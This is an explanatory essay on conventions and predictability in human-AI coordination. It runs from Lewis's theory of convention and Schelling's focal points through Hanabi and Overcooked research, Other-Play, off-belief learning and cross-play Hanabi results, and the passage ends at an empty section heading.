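# Can AI systems follow conventions well enough to be predictable partners?

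## What a convention is and what makes a partner predictable

A convention is a shared way of acting that people keep to because they expect one another to keep to it. The usual example is which side of the road to drive on. Two drivers who meet pass safely if both keep right or both keep left, and collide otherwise. Neither side is better in itself, so each driver needs to guess correctly which side the other will take. A person who shares a road, a game or a job with an AI system also has to guess what it will do next, and the guess is much easier if the system follows conventions the person already knows.

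Game theorists write the drivers' situation as a table. The first number in each cell is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Choosing which side of the road to drive on is a coordination game, in which the parties do best by matching their choices and more than one match would work. Two drivers can both keep left or both keep right. Each of these matches is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither driver gains by switching sides alone, and the payoffs don't favour one over the other. Matching can also mean taking different parts. The philosophical note *Convention for One* (2026) gives the example of two dancers, one of whom steps forward while the other steps back.

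### Lewis's definition

Most philosophers who write about convention still start from the account that David Lewis gave in *Convention* (1969). Lewis wanted to answer a puzzle about language. If conventions are agreements, words cannot get their meanings by convention, because nobody ever agreed on those meanings and the first agreement would already have needed a language. Lewis replied that a convention needs no agreement, only a coordination problem that keeps coming back and people who expect the same solution to it. In the full version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, a regularity in how a group acts in some recurring situation is a convention when five conditions hold:

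1. Everyone follows the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to follow it.
3. Everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
4. Everyone wants all to follow it, provided that at least all but one do.
5. Some rival regularity, which nobody could follow at the same time, would have had the same support if at least all but one had followed that instead.

The five conditions must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on. The fourth condition describes a shared interest in conforming. A driver who keeps right wants the last driver on the left to keep right too. The fifth makes conventions arbitrary, since keeping left would have worked just as well.

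One of Lewis's examples comes from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the phone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Both people wanted to reconnect, but if both dialled, they would get a busy signal. Residents got into the habit of having the original caller ring back while the other person waited. No one decreed this, and new residents learned it from others or from experience.

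Philosophers have disputed nearly every part of the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Ken Binmore and Richard Moore reject the common-knowledge requirement, and that Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree. The study of machines needs only the core that, according to *Convention for One*, later work has kept: a convention is an arbitrary solution to a coordination problem.

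It is less clear whether a machine can be a *party* to a convention. Lewis thought that a child who conforms to a language without any reason for doing so is not a party to its convention, and the same might be true of a car that keeps right only because its programmers made it do so. An oncoming driver has little reason to care about this, as long as the car keeps right and the driver can count on it to do so.

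### Focal points and precedent

People can sometimes match their choices without talking or having any history together. The economist Thomas Schelling asked a group of students when and where they would go to meet a stranger in New York City if they couldn't contact the stranger first. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The station stands out, and each student could expect others to see that, even though it was no better a place to meet than any other. Game theorists call such an option a focal point. In a simpler test, Schelling offered a prize to pairs who both named heads or both named tails, and 31 of 44 people said heads.

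Lewis treats precedent as one kind of focal point, where a solution stands out because it worked last time. But precedent can be ambiguous. Suppose Ann rang Bob yesterday, the line went dead, and Ann rang back. Today Bob rings Ann and the line goes dead again. Ann should dial if the precedent was "Ann rings back", but Bob should if it was "the original caller rings back". Lewis points out that any past case resembles the present one in countless ways, and that precedent works only because people happen to notice the same few resemblances.

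This seems to me the part of the theory that ought to worry anyone who builds AI partners.

A network that learned a game by trial and error may respond to quite different similarities between situations than a human partner does. If so, their shared history would not lead them to the same next move.

### Laws, morals and conventions

An AI system can follow explicit rules but miss unwritten ones. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, describes a legal norm as an explicit rule that the state lays down, with stated penalties. Most conventions are not written down like this. Some are also laws, such as driving on the right in the United States. Lewis argued that the law makes this practice no less conventional, because a driver who expected everyone else to keep left would keep left too, whatever the police did.

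Moral norms differ from conventions because people's commitment to them does not depend on what others do. "Nobody else pays" is a passable excuse for not paying dues, in Bicchieri's example, but "the other soldiers did it too" does not excuse an atrocity. Paying dues is a social norm, which falls between convention and morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), people comply with a social norm when they believe both that others follow it and that others think it ought to be followed. Social norms often conflict with self-interest and rely on praise and blame. A pure convention doesn't need praise or blame, because a driver who expects others to keep right already wants to do the same.

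A machine may obey the law and mean well without having learned any conventions. For example, traffic law often doesn't specify which of two cars should go first through a gap that fits only one.

### How predictable is predictable enough

A partner is predictable if people can forecast its next action well enough to choose their own. How accurate the forecast must be depends on how bad a wrong guess would be, and Lewis worked through the arithmetic. Let *p* be driver A's confidence that B will keep right. In the table above, A's average payoff is *p* for keeping right and 1 − *p* for keeping left, so A should keep right whenever *p* is above 0.5.

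Now change the payoffs. A match on the first option pays 3, but choosing the first option while the partner chooses the second costs 26. The second option pays 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. The first option is then the better choice only if

3*p* − 26(1 − *p*) > 1 − *p*,

which works out to *p* > 0.9. Someone who is 80% sure of the partner should take the safer option and give up the better outcome. So a partner whom people can forecast four times in five may be fine in a card game and still be a menace at a road junction.

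### Hanabi and Overcooked

Much of the research on AI partners uses two cooperative games. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, put forward the card game Hanabi as a test because players succeed in it only by reading one another's intentions. Two to five players form a team. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team builds one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and earns a point per card, so a perfect score is 25. Players see everyone's cards but their own. On each turn a player does one of three things:

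- **Hint.** The player picks a teammate and a colour or rank, and points out every card of that colour or rank in the teammate's hand. This uses up one of eight shared tokens.
- **Discard.** The player throws a card away, which recovers a token.
- **Play.** The player lays down a card. If it is the next one in its stack, it stays. If not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

The game ends when the team completes all five stacks or loses its third life, or one round after someone draws the last card. Under the published rules, a team that loses all its lives scores 0, but many researchers count the cards it had played up to then. Scores from different studies are therefore not always comparable.

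Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to spell out the colour and rank of the 25 cards it needs to play. Hints therefore have to convey more than their literal content. Suppose a player holds one red card, a 1, and the red stack is still empty. A teammate points to the card and says "red". The hint doesn't state the card's rank, but the teammate would have little reason to use a scarce hint on it unless it were ready to play, so the player plays it. A player using grounded play, which means reading a partner's action only for its literal content, would keep the card in hand. Bard and colleagues observe that even beginners give and understand hints with implied meanings during their first game, and experienced players have built elaborate systems on top of this practice.

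Overcooked is a video game about a shared kitchen. In the simplified version that Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, dish it up and serve it, as often as they can before time runs out. They have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way.

### Four properties that studies run together

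Studies of AI partners often report a team score, and it is easy to read more into the score than it measures. Four properties need keeping apart:

- **Joint score:** how many points the team makes.
- **Resemblance to humans:** how closely the agent's choices match what a person would do in the same position.
- **Predictability to humans:** how often a person can tell what the agent will do next.
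- **Ability to adapt:** how far the agent changes its behaviour to suit the partner it has.

Hanabi programs can follow a shared convention and still be hard for a human partner to predict. One hand-written program, HatBot, assigns a number to each possible recommendation for a teammate. It adds up the numbers for all its teammates, takes a remainder, and chooses a hint that stands for that remainder. Each teammate can see the others' hands, so they can work out the others' numbers and subtract to find their own. A related program, WTFWThat, uses similar arithmetic to tell teammates about the cards themselves, and five copies of it average 24.89 points out of 25. Bard and colleagues judge that people could learn HatBot's code, though it is not intuitive, but that WTFWThat's bookkeeping is impractical for them. Predictability therefore depends partly on what the human partner has had the chance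 to learn.

Human-style play does not always lower scores. FireFlower, a program with conventions modelled on those of human players, averages 21.78 points in four-player games, compared with 24.83 for WTFWThat. In two-player games, FireFlower averages 22.56 and WTFWThat 19.45.

An agent can also score highly without being able to adapt. SmartBot averages 22.99 in two-player Hanabi by tracking what every player can infer, assuming that they all run SmartBot. When that assumption is wrong, its inferences can rule out every possible identity for a card in its own hand. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), an Overcooked agent kept adding onions when its human partner wanted to make tomato soup, which produced mixed soups worth nothing.

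Resemblance to humans doesn't guarantee much either. Carroll and colleagues used behavioural cloning, which trains a model to copy recorded human actions. On three of five kitchen layouts, most of the resulting models did about as well with copies of themselves as an average person. But the models sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other. While stuck, they were very easy to predict but useless as partners. The researchers then added a rule that broke the deadlock with a random move.

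Adapting can make a partner harder to predict. When two people meet in a corridor and both step to the same side, then both step back, they keep blocking each other because each is adapting. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) cites people's habit of adapting to partners as an example of their "unpredictable dynamics" in Overcooked. Its experimenters therefore tested their agents with 25 real players.

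The most direct test of predictability would ask people to name the agent's next move before it happens and count how often they are right. Ratings are a weaker substitute. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) reports task scores alongside people's ratings of fluency, trust, satisfaction and work balance, but none of these ratings is a forecast. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) starts from the plausible expectation that people will find a partner with rules drawn from human strategies more predictable than one that learned by itself, but this is a premise of the study's design, not a finding about forecasts. Predictability can also come from the interface. The Overcooked display in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) draws arrows to show people where the AI cook will probably go next.

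### Who the partner is

A result also depends on whom the agent played with. In *self-play*, an agent trains or is tested with copies of itself. This has worked very well in competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake only helps. Carroll and colleagues use a small example to show why cooperation is different. In their competitive game, the AI plans for a payoff of 3 and gets 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative game, it plans for 8 because it expects the human to make the best move, and gets 1 when the human doesn't. Self-play never exposes this weakness, because the copies share every habit, including the arbitrary ones.

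*Cross-play* tests an agent with partners it did not train with, often agents from separate runs of the same training program. Bard and colleagues tested two kinds of learning agent this way. The best versions of each averaged more than 20 points in two-player self-play, but teams that mixed agents from different runs scored barely above zero because the agents in each run had learned their own conventions.

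*Zero-shot coordination* is the goal of working with an independently trained partner from the first encounter, without prior agreement on the task. Cross-play is the natural way to measure it, and several training methods aim at it. *Ad hoc teamwork* is broader, since the agent joins unfamiliar teammates of any design, human or machine, and adapts to them as it goes. In the test that Bard and colleagues propose, the agent studies ten games that its future teammates played among themselves, then joins them for one game.

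Human partners may be less patient than that. A player may tolerate a few bad games, but a driver at a junction has only a few seconds. An AI system among people is much like a new resident of Oberlin whose phone call has just been cut off. We need evidence on whether it can follow an existing convention and, when it does not know the convention, whether it can learn it within the few encounters a person will allow.

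## Theory: how strangers could choose the same convention

AI agents from different companies may have nobody to learn a convention from before they first meet, unlike new residents of Oberlin, who could learn the phone rule from their neighbours. The theory of zero-shot coordination therefore starts with the people who build the agents. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) imagine several designers whose agents will have to work together on tasks that none of the designers knows in advance. The designers can't discuss the tasks, but they can agree beforehand on a learning rule, which is a general recipe for producing a way of acting in any task. Each designer then applies the rule alone, and the agents first meet in the test. The problem is to find the rule the designers should agree on. Hu and colleagues have in mind cases like self-driving cars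 from several firms, which run into new traffic situations every day.

The designers also have no shared names for things. One designer's "lever 3" may be another's "lever 8", so they can't settle on "always pull lever 3". This assumption rules out Schelling's focal points, such as Grand Central Terminal, which stands out because of what people know about New York. The agents can't use that kind of knowledge. They can use only the structure of the task, meaning what each action leads to and what reward it brings.

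Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Off-Team Learning* that "zero-shot coordination" has come to mean two things. The term is used loosely for working with any new partner, including people, and strictly for how well agents from separate runs of the same learning rule score together. The theorems below concern the strict sense, and whether they help with people is a separate question.

### The model and its notation

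Researchers usually describe the task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Several agents act in a shared world, each sees only part of it, and all receive the same reward. Hanabi fits this description, with the full arrangement of cards and tokens as the state of the world. For two agents, the notation is:

- *s* is the state of the world, and *a*¹ and *a*² are the two agents' actions. Together they determine the shared reward and the probabilities of the next state.
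- τ¹ is agent 1's history, which is everything that agent has observed and done so far.
- π¹ is agent 1's policy. For every possible history, it gives the probability of each action. A joint policy π = (π¹, π²) has one policy for each agent.
- *J*(π¹, π²) is the total reward that the pair can expect.

Self-play searches for the joint policy with the highest *J*(π¹, π²). Suppose designers A and B each use self-play and get joint policies (A¹, A²) and (B¹, B²). Their cross-play score is the average of *J*(A¹, B²) and *J*(B¹, A²). It can be far below either self-play score, because a game can have many top-scoring joint policies, and half of one may score poorly when paired with half of another.

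### The lever game

Hu and colleagues show the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. If every lever has a reward of 1, they can only choose at random and average 0.1.

Lowering one lever's payoff to 0.9 makes the game slightly worse in principle, but it gives the strangers something to agree on.

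| Rule that both strangers follow | Score with own training partner | Score with a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Pull the lever that pays 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In self-play, the two copies happen to favour one of the nine better levers early on. That lever then earns them more than the others, so they choose it more often, until they always pull it. Another run with different random numbers will probably settle on a different lever. Agents from two separate runs therefore match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Self-play never settles on the odd lever out, because it pays less than the 1 that the copies can reliably earn in training, even though it is the only lever that strangers can single out.

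The best lever to pull depends on the partner. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, note that an agent whose future partners all come from self-play should pull one of the nine better levers at random, since those partners will never pull the 0.9 lever. Pulling the 0.9 lever makes sense only if the partner has reasoned the same way, so every designer must adopt the rule for the theory to work.

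### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a training objective called Other-Play:

π\* = argmax over π of E<sub>φ∼Φ</sub> [ *J*(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

Here φ is a symmetry of the game, which means it renames states, actions and observations without changing the rewards or probabilities. Φ is the set of all such symmetries. φ(π²) is agent 2's policy after the renaming, so if agent 2 pulls lever 3 under π² and φ renames lever 3 as lever 7, then it pulls lever 7 under φ(π²). E<sub>φ∼Φ</sub> is the average over all symmetries, each equally likely, and "argmax" picks the joint policy with the highest average. Other-Play therefore looks for the policy that scores best on average with a partner who plays the same way but may have made every arbitrary choice differently.

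In the lever game, a symmetry can shuffle the nine better levers in any of 362,880 ways but must leave the 0.9 lever in place. If the joint policy is "both pull lever 3", a random renaming makes the partner equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the policy scores 1/9 under the objective. No renaming changes the policy "both pull the 0.9 lever", so it scores 0.9.

The objective may look lopsided, because it renames only one partner. Hu and colleagues show that this makes no difference:

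E<sub>φ</sub> *J*(π¹, φ(π²))
= E<sub>φ₁,φ₂</sub> *J*(φ₁(π¹), φ₁φ₂(π²))
= E<sub>φ₁,φ₂</sub> *J*(φ₁(π¹), φ₂(π²))

The first step applies the same renaming to both partners, which can't change their score. The second step works because a random symmetry followed by a fixed one is still a random symmetry. The last line is the average score of two strangers who have each made the arbitrary choices at random. Without shared labels, a learning rule can't favour one renaming over another, so this is also the score the designers should expect in the test. Hu and colleagues conclude that Other-Play is the best rule for everyone to use, and that no designer would gain by being the only one to abandon it.

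In practice, each agent sees the game through its own random renaming in every training episode. For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues shuffle the five colours, which gives 120 symmetries. An agent can't learn a code that depends on a particular colour if its partner sees different colours each time. In one odd code of this kind, learned by a pair of self-play agents, the first agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and the second took the hint to mean "play your second card".

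Other-Play does not remove every arbitrary code. One agent trained with it used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card". This code still works when the colours are shuffled, but a stranger would have no way of guessing it.

### Cat and Dog

Members of the same group returned to the problem a year later with a different game and a different learning rule. In the Cat and Dog game of Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, Alice sees an animal that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Bob has to guess which it is, but a barrier blocks his view. Alice can send a signal by leaving a light on or off, which costs nothing. She can also pay 5 to remove the barrier, or end the game. The two share these payoffs:

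| What Alice does | What Bob does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the game | Nothing | 1 |
| Removes the barrier | Names the animal he sees | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Signals with the light | Guesses right | 10 |
| Signals with the light | Guesses wrong | −10 |
| Signals with the light | Declines to guess | 0.5 |

If they have agreed that "on" means cat, signalling is clearly best. But "on" could just as well mean dog. Let *p* be the probability that Bob uses Alice's code, and suppose he acts on it. Signalling then beats removing the barrier only if

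10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 5,

which works out to *p* > 0.75. A stranger who is equally likely to use either code gives *p* = 0.5 and an average payoff of 0, so Alice does better even by ending the game at once. Between 0.55 and 0.75, signalling is better than ending the game but still worse than removing the barrier.

Hu and colleagues trained ten self-play agents separately, all of which learned to signal, and then paired them with each other. About half the pairings scored 10 and the rest −10, depending on whether the two agents had learned the same code. Many of the language models tested in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) also signal to strangers.

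Other-Play would avoid this mistake. Swapping "on" and "off" turns one code into the other, so the objective values signalling at 0 (the average of 10 and −10) and removing the barrier at 5. Off-belief learning reaches the same answer without needing a list of the symmetries.

### Off-belief learning

The literal content of a Hanabi hint holds whoever gives it, but any implied meaning depends on the partner's habits. Off-belief learning removes the implied meanings and then adds them back in controlled steps. The first round of training works like this:

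1. The designers fix a base policy, π₀. Usually it picks legal actions completely at random.
2. Whenever an agent has to act, it works out what the hidden state might be *as if π₀ had chosen every past action*. A random player's choice of hint does not depend on what would be useful to know, so the choice itself is no evidence. Only the literal content of the hint counts.
3. The agent compares its options on the assumption that everyone will play the *new* policy, π₁, from now on.
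4. It picks the option with the highest expected reward. In the exact version it picks better options with higher probability, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly it favours them.

Hu and colleagues write the value of a position as

*V*<sup>π₀→π₁</sup>(τⁱ) = E<sub>τ∼B<sub>π₀</sub>(τⁱ)</sub> [ *V*<sup>π₁</sup>(τ) ].

Here τⁱ is what agent *i* has seen and done, τ is a possible full history of the game, and B<sub>π₀</sub>(τⁱ) gives the probability of each full history given τⁱ, assuming π₀ produced it. *V*<sup>π₁</sup>(τ) is the expected reward after τ when everyone plays π₁.

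Cat and Dog shows why agents need to assume one policy for past moves and another for future ones. Suppose Bob sees the light on. A random Alice would have left it on equally often for a cat and a dog, so guessing would earn 0 on average, and Bob instead takes the 0.5 for declining to guess. Alice can work out that Bob will do this, so signalling would earn her 0.5, while ending the game would earn 1. Removing the barrier would earn 5, because Bob would see the animal and name it, so she removes it. All ten off-belief agents learned this and scored 5 with one another.

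An older approach, the cognitive hierarchy, also builds up from a random player, but its first level expects the partner to act at random in the future too. Alice then has no reason to remove the barrier, because a random Bob might name the wrong animal even when he can see it. The agents that Hu and colleagues trained this way ended the game at the first level and went straight to arbitrary codes at higher levels.

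Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a game as large as Hanabi, so Hu and colleagues train a neural network, the belief model, to guess a player's hidden hand from the history under π₀. During training, the agent takes an action in the real game and also in an imaginary one, where the belief model has dealt it a possible hand. The program simulates the partner's reply in the imaginary game, and the agent learns from the reward there. Hu and colleagues point out that an ordinary self-play agent given the literal facts as extra input would still develop conventions, because it would learn from games in which the partner's habits carried information.

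With π₀ and the temperature fixed, the exact method has only one possible result. On the last turn, the value of each action depends only on the rewards and on beliefs about the past, which π₀ determines. Those values determine how the last player acts, which determines the values on the turn before, and so on back to the first turn. Two designers who use the same π₀ and temperature therefore arrive at the same policy without any contact.

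### How higher levels build meaning

A purely literal partner would be frustrating in Hanabi, since there aren't enough hints to spell everything out. Hu and colleagues therefore repeat the process with π₁ as the new base policy. A level-2 agent interprets past actions as those of a level-1 player, who no longer acts randomly but tends to make useful moves and share useful facts. If a level-1 player passes up a move that looked good, the level-2 agent can infer that the player probably saw something that made the move bad. Level 3 interprets past actions as level-2 play, and so on. Each level's interpretation follows from the level below, so separate runs should arrive at the same interpretations.

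*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) reports that the convention gap, the margin by which cards fail less often than literal information predicts, rises from 1.57 percentage points at level 1 to 21.68 at level 5. But agents at every level fail to learn a kind of hint that human players in the data occasionally gave, which touches one card to say something about another. Reasoning upward from random play therefore produces conventions, but not all the ones people have.

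The uniqueness result also covers only games in which players take turns. In the left-or-right driving game, both drivers choose at once and the game ends, so there are no past moves to reinterpret. Off-belief learning is then the same as self-play and can settle on either side. Hu and colleagues suggest treating one driver as moving first without the other seeing the move. This restores a unique answer, but the answer can depend on which driver is treated as first, so the designers would also have to agree on the order.

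Approximation also causes problems. In Cat and Dog, separate runs began to differ at higher levels because some situations came up too rarely for the agents to learn them well. Cui and colleagues describe a related weakness in Hanabi. The belief model learns from one level's games, but training the next level requires it to interpret the next level's games, which can look quite different. In one test on a harder version of Hanabi with two lives, the share of turns on which the standard belief model produced usable hands fell to 83%. The share stayed above 99.5% for a model that Cui and colleagues trained partly on the next level's games.

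### Finding symmetries that nobody has listed

Other-Play needs someone to supply Φ, as its inventors acknowledge. This is easy for card colours and much harder for a busy junction. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) have each agent search for symmetries itself. The agent first trains several high-scoring policies by self-play, then looks for renamings that keep their scores high. This can also find equivalences that are not exact symmetries. For example, a pair might earn a reward at once by matching on one action, or the same reward a step later by matching on another. The two routes pass through different states, so swapping them changes the game, but they are worth the same, and strangers could easily pick different ones.

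Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, do without a list altogether. Many training programs already give agents a small bonus for acting unpredictably, to keep them exploring. Forkel and colleagues make it much larger. They illustrate the effect with a one-round game in which both players receive the payoff shown:

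| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Option 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Option 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Option 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agents trained by self-play settle on option 1 or 2 and earn 2, but strangers who do this average 0. Option 3 guarantees 1. With a large enough bonus for unpredictability, the training objective has a single peak. Swapping options 1 and 2 doesn't change the objective, so it can't move the peak, and the policy there must give the two options equal probability. After training, the agent takes its most probable action, which here is option 3. Forkel and colleagues prove a version of this for every Dec-POMDP. Above some level of the bonus, idealised training leads to the same policy from any starting point, and that policy respects every symmetry.

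The policy may still be a bad one. Forkel and colleagues tried a version of Cat and Dog in which removing the barrier lowers the payoff by 8, leaving 2, which is still better than the 1 for ending the game. But an Alice who has trained with a very unpredictable Bob can't count on him to name the animal in front of him, so she ends the game, and the agents agree with one another on this worse option.

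### Ties between equally good rules

Even a complete list of symmetries may not be enough. Treutlein and colleagues made the "no labels" assumption precise and found that the optimality proof for Other-Play had overlooked a case. In their *label-free coordination game*, each designer receives the same task with its parts renamed at random and applies a learning algorithm, σ, to this copy to obtain a joint policy. The policies are then translated back into the original names, and the team takes one agent from each designer. *U*(σ₁, σ₂) is the team's average score over all the renamings. The *label-free coordination problem* is to find the best single algorithm to recommend to every designer, which is the σ that maximizes *U*(σ, σ).

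Other-Play solves this problem if all the policies with the best Other-Play score work together. In the two-stage lever game they don't. Two players choose between two levers, twice. A match pays 1 and a miss costs 1, and each player sees the other's first pull before the second round. Strangers can only pull at random in the first round, so they match half the time. If they do match, they can use this success in either of two ways:

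- **Repeat:** both pull the same lever again.
- **Switch:** both move to the other lever.

After a miss, both players pull at random again. Each rule averages 0 in the first round and 1/2 in the second, and no policy has a better Other-Play score. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always miss after a first-round match, and they average −1/2. If each designer's training run is equally likely to produce either rule, the overall average is 0, no better than pulling at random throughout.

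Treutlein and colleagues fix this with a tie-break. Each designer trains several policies with Other-Play, scores them with a shared function, and keeps the highest-scoring one. In their experiments, the function was a fixed, randomly weighted neural network that turned records of play into numbers. They prove that Other-Play with a suitable tie-break solves the label-free problem.

Treutlein and colleagues also think that sharing a random scoring function defeats the purpose, because designers who do so have agreed on an arbitrary convention, which they were supposed to do without. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the formal problem is the wrong one. They propose letting designers share high-level ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds, though they admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. A preference for simple rules might count as an idea,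 and it would favour repeating over switching.

What players can coordinate on depends on what counts as a symmetry. With ten levers instead of two, repeating and switching are no longer tied. After a match there is one lever to repeat but nine to switch to, so repeating is the only reliable choice. Yet under an older theory of choosing between equilibria, by the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, the players would pull at random in both rounds. Treutlein and colleagues explain that this theory's symmetries can reshuffle the second round's levers independently of the first, so no lever can be identified as "the lever that worked last time". This is a mathematical version of Lewis's point about precedent, that players can build on a past success only if they agree on what would count as doing the same thing again.

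### Conventions that form during play

Strangers who meet more than once can form a convention as they go. Muglich and colleagues describe a two-round game in which two players each pull one of three levers, scoring 1 if they match and 0 if they miss. They match a third of the time in the first round, and if they do, they both repeat their choice. If they miss, they both pull the one lever that neither has pulled. They therefore always match in the second round, for an average total score of 4/3.

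Other-Play finds this solution, but off-belief learning doesn't. To apply off-belief learning, the designers have to treat one player as moving first in secret. The second player assumes that hidden pull is random, so every lever looks equally good. The first player expects the second to pull at random, so it has no reason to prefer a lever either. They average only 2/3 in total, because they can't use what happened in the first round.

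Hayler and colleagues make the general objection that an agent that reinterprets the whole past as random play also discards any convention it has just formed with its partner. Hu and colleagues concede much of this in the off-belief paper. They observe that people commonly adapt to each other and introduce conventions within a game, and they call for new methods that can do the same.

Sometimes partners need a signal before they can form a convention. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026), two players must pick the same card out of five equally good ones. Other-Play stops an agent from always picking green, but gives it no other way to choose. Benintendi and colleagues let each agent see where its partner is directing its attention and train both to converge on the same object. The agents also get seven steps to point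 at cards before the final choice. Software agents can share their attention directly, but a human partner would have to show it through gaze or gesture, and the agent would have to read it correctly.

### Conventions that people already have

The most serious limit for an AI system among people is the starting assumption that agents know only the game itself. Left and right are symmetric in the driving table, so Other-Play gives "keep right" the same value as "keep left" or a coin toss. In a country where everyone keeps right, an agent that knows only the table will do badly, however well it has trained. Treutlein and colleagues give driving on a particular side of the street as an example of the outside information they leave out.

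Suppose that in Cat and Dog, nearly everyone in a town uses "on" for cat, so Alice can be 95% sure of Bob's code. Signalling is then worth 10 × 0.95 − 10 × 0.05 = 9, while removing the barrier is worth 5. An agent that removes the barrier anyway loses 4. It is also a slightly odd partner, because it accepts a lower payoff to tell Bob something he would usually have understood from the signal.

Defenders of these methods can reasonably reply that some coordination failures are worse than others. Hayler and colleagues distinguish *under-coordination*, where agents fall back on a safe option although a better convention was available, from *over-coordination*, where they rely on a convention that their partner doesn't share. They prefer under-coordination because over-coordination can be catastrophic. In Cat and Dog, if Alice cautiously removes the barrier, the pair earns at most 5 points less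 than with a perfect signal, while a misunderstood signal leaves them 15 points worse off than removing the barrier would have.

"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination argues that if separate runs of one learning rule can't produce agents that work together, those agents are unlikely to work with people, so compatibility among machines is an easy first test. Early results gave this argument some support. The Other-Play agent scored higher with human Hanabi players than a self-play agent did, and agents trained with off-belief learning later did better than earlier methods when paired with a model trained on human games.

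The case for caution depends on how good the safe option is. In Cat and Dog, the safe option is worth half the maximum, but the five-card game has no safe option. Two drivers who wait for each other at a junction are safe for the moment, but one of them still has to go first. The case also weakens as an agent gathers evidence about its partner, because an agent that is 95% sure which code its partner is using has little reason to ignore it.

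The two aims can be partly combined. Off-belief learning works from any base policy, so designers could start from a model of how people play instead of a random player. The agent would then interpret its partner's past actions as if a person had taken them. But the designers would need to agree on whose behaviour to copy, and the agent would learn the convention from records of people rather than work it out from the structure of the game.

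## Simulation tests: trained agents paired with strangers

Researchers test whether separately trained agents are compatible by pairing each one with all the others and recording each pair's average score in a grid called a cross-play matrix. The cell in row *i* and column *j* holds the score for agents *i* and *j*, written *J*(πᵢ, πⱼ).

In the game Cat and Dog, for example, Alice tells Bob which animal she sees by leaving a light on or off. Suppose self-play agents A and B learned that "on" means cat, while C and D learned that it means dog.

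| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| **B** | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| **C** | −10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| **D** | −10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |

On the diagonal, each agent plays with a copy of itself and scores 10. The other cells average −3.3. Researchers usually report the gap between these two averages, but the pattern of scores is also informative. For example, rows A and B are identical because the two agents use the same code.

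### How far Hanabi scores fall

Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, paired 128 agents from nine training methods in two-player Hanabi and ran 2,500 games per pairing, almost 41 million in all. The agents are now several generations old, but the results show two kinds of stranger.

| Training method | With a copy | With other runs of the same method | With other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
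| SAD with Other-Play and a prediction task | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 |
| SAD with Any-Play and a prediction task | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 |

SAD (the Simplified Action Decoder) is a self-play method that gives agents extra information about each other's actions during training. The prediction task trains agents to guess what they can't see. SAD agents lost more than 80% of their score when they were paired with other SAD agents. Off-belief agents lost nothing with one another but did very badly with all other agents, averaging 1.0 out of 25 with partners from three methods that weren't designed for playing with strangers.

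Lucas and Allen suggest that agents trained in other ways are unlikely to find the one policy that off-belief training runs share. The off-belief agents were level-5, so the result doesn't show how a purely literal level-1 agent would have performed.

Any-Play is Lucas and Allen's own method. At the start of each training game, one agent receives a random number and is rewarded if its partner can guess the number from how it plays, so the partner practices with many styles. Agents trained this way scored a point or two lower in self-play but had the best average score when paired with agents trained by other methods.

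That average depends heavily on which agents are in the pool. Of the 104 agents that Lucas and Allen borrowed from earlier work, 92 were built on the same algorithm. A Hanabi programming contest in 2018 and 2019 had a different mix of programs and also showed a drop, with winning scores of 20.6 for teams of copies and 13.2 for mixed teams.

### Clashing conventions or unfamiliar situations

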